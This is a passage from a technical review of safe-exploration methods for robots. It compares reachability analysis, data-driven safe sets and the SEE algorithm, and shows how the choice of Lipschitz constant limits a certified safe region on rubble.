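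For a full model, a program works through a grid of states, much as in the earlier example of a robot braking before an edge, but it gives each state a value V rather than only keeping or removing it. V starts as the distance from the nearest limit, negative if the state is past that limit. The program then finds the best V that the robot can guarantee one short step later. If that is lower than the state's current V, the program lowers the state's V to match. It repeats this until no values change.

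The states where V is still at least 0 form the largest set from which the robot can avoid failure under the model. Inside this control-invariant set, the learner can choose any action, as long as the robot takes the action with the highest worst-case V whenever it reaches the boundary.

In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues combined reachability analysis with learning. They model the part of the robot's motion they understand and treat the rest as a disturbance. A Gaussian process learns the disturbance from the difference between predicted and real movement. The next reachability calculation assumes the disturbance stays within two or three standard deviations of the Gaussian process's mean. As this range narrows, the safe set usually grows.

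If the learned range is too narrow, the safe region can be too large, so the method compares each new measurement with the predicted range during the run. When a measurement comes close to the edge of the range or falls outside it, the robot shrinks the region to states with at least the current V and takes the safe action at the new boundary.

Without this check, the proof requires the predicted range to be right along the whole outer boundary of the safe set. With it, the robot stays safe even if the range is wrong there, as long as the robot detects the problem in time and the range is right everywhere along at least one boundary further out, where V is between 0 and its current value.

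Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor whose altitude had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m. They deliberately gave it a 60-second flight path that went outside those limits. The first run used a cautious range and went as planned. In the second run, the learned range was too narrow, so the computed region was too large. The quadrotor detected the error five seconds into the flight, shrank its region several times and stayed within its limits. The region it computed afterwards lay between the first two.

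In another experiment, they started with a range ten times narrower than the cautious one. With the standard method, which has no check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the safest known state and stayed there until it could compute a better region. The Prague loop has no comparable step.

The size of the calculation limits where a team can use it. A grid with 50 values per variable has 125,000 states for the quadrotor's three variables (altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed) and about 15.6 billion for a robot described by six variables (pitch, roll and four flipper angles).

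### Safe sets straight from recorded runs

A newer method doesn't need equations of motion. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, use only recorded runs and a Lipschitz constant. Each record i contains a state xᵢ, the control the robot used there and the velocity vᵢ at which the state changed. In another state x, the same control must produce a velocity within L times the distance between x and xᵢ. The program looks for the record with the best guaranteed result:

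```
guaranteed rate at x = the maximum over i of
                       p·vᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖·‖p‖
```

Here p points in the direction V increases fastest. Suppose p has length 1 and L is 3. A record 0.5 away, in which V rose at a rate of 2, guarantees a rate of at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A record 1 away with a rate of 2.5 guarantees only 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the nearer record is more useful even though its rate was lower.

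Choi and colleagues prove that a safe set computed from these guaranteed rates always lies inside the true safe set. The robot can therefore start in a small region with a reliable backup policy, collect data near the edge, compute a larger region and repeat. An exploration policy chooses actions while the robot is well inside the region, and a safety policy takes over near the boundary.

They tested the method in simulation on the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. The state had three variables: airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. After 20 rounds and 430 one-second flights, the region contained 51.6% of the true safe set, and no flight had broken a limit. Each round took about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics card, so all 20 took about 13 hours.

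The proof assumes that L is large enough, but the team estimated its values from flight data. The experiments also started from states chosen near the edge of the region, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real aircraft.

### When a larger L stops all growth

A designer who doesn't know L might choose a high value, since that never makes these proofs less safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* shows how much this can limit the region proved safe. Its algorithm, SEE, starts with the model described earlier, which lists the possible results of each action. It finds the largest region in which every listed result is safe and leaves the robot with another permitted action. It then uses data from that region to replace each list there with the one true result. Outside the region, it deletes any result that would require a change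 faster than L allows, and the next region it finds is at least as large as the last.

The paper proves that the lists only get shorter and the region only grows, until neither can improve the other. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process ends after a finite number of rounds. The final region can still be smaller than the true safe set, because some uncertainty may remain. Finding every result that can be deleted is too slow in general, so the practical version deletes only those that fail a simpler test.

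The researchers ran SEE on three simulated tasks, without a single safety violation. It found 100% of the true safe region for an object moving along a line, 52% for a pendulum and 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. In the first task they also varied L, whose true value was 1.73:

| L used | Share of the true safe region found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

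Setting L about 16% too high stopped nearly all growth. SEE uses data to enlarge the region, and the larger region then provides more data, so growth never starts if the first data rule out too little. Prior knowledge mattered just as much. SEE was given the exact dynamics in a small area at the start, and when the researchers halved the radius of that area in the state space, it found only 0.4% of the safe region.

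The paper advises starting with a high L and lowering it until the region is reasonably large, but never below the true value. This is risky on a real robot because the true value is unknown, and damage to the robot may be the first sign that L is too low. The paper also suggests estimating L from existing data by fitting a distribution to the steepest changes found in random samples. This can work if the data include the steepest changes, but data from safe driving may not.

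### Would these assumptions hold on rubble?

The table compares the methods with the Prague loop. The fourth column gives the number of variables in the main tests, not the most a method could handle.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Variables | Evidence on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator-and-SVM loop | The simulator never clears an unsafe state; new states resemble the SVM's calibration examples | No unsafe states with simulator checks alone; a limited risk per decision with the SVM | 2 | 20 learning runs on a pallet, without the SVM |
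| Bıyık and colleagues | Smooth, repeatable movement with known constants | The robot can always return | 1 | None |
| SafeMDP | Smooth safety score; known, repeatable movement | Probably safe, and explores everything safely reachable | 2 | None |
| Shinde and colleagues | Smooth safety score; known probabilities of slipping | Probably safe; able to return in the grid version only | 2 | Arm demonstration in two arrangements |
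| Baumann and colleagues | Smooth safety score and movement; constant monitoring | Probably safe, and finds the best policy within reach | 2 controller settings, plus the starting state | Pendulum that never fell |
| Akametalu and colleagues | The disturbance stays in its predicted range along a suitable boundary | The robot stays in a safe set | 3 | Quadrotor flights |
| Choi and colleagues | Smooth movement with a known constant; a reliable backup | The region lies inside the true safe set | 3 | None |
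| SEE | Smooth, repeatable movement; a starting model that includes the truth | Safe growth until data and region cannot improve each other | 2 to 3 | None |

The Prague group replies that the assumptions behind these methods are hard to justify for tracks on rubble. In the ledge example, suppose a sensor under the robot hits the edge of any ledge 13 cm or higher, and the impact jumps to 25 m/s². After the drive off the 11 cm ledge, the rule with L = 2 marks everything up to 14 cm as safe, so the robot may try 13 cm and break the sensor. No finite L can describe the jump exactly. If ledges came only in whole centimetres, L = 10 would cover it, but the robot would then stop at 8 cm, because the margin there allows only another 0.9 cm. Rubble has many such jumps, for example when a track loses contact or a brick starts to roll.

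A designer can sometimes choose a score that starts to change before the jump. In their container tests, Shinde and colleagues added a term to the tipping angle that rises as the arm approaches a container, so the score changes before they touch. This works when the robot can see what it is about to hit, but it gives no warning of a brick that only looks firm.

The reply is strongest where the robot knows the obstacle's shape. A simulator can then calculate that the sensor will hit a 13 cm ledge without assuming anything about smoothness. But a loose brick missing from the simulator's model violates the Prague group's own assumption too, and that assumption is no easier to check on rubble than a value of L.
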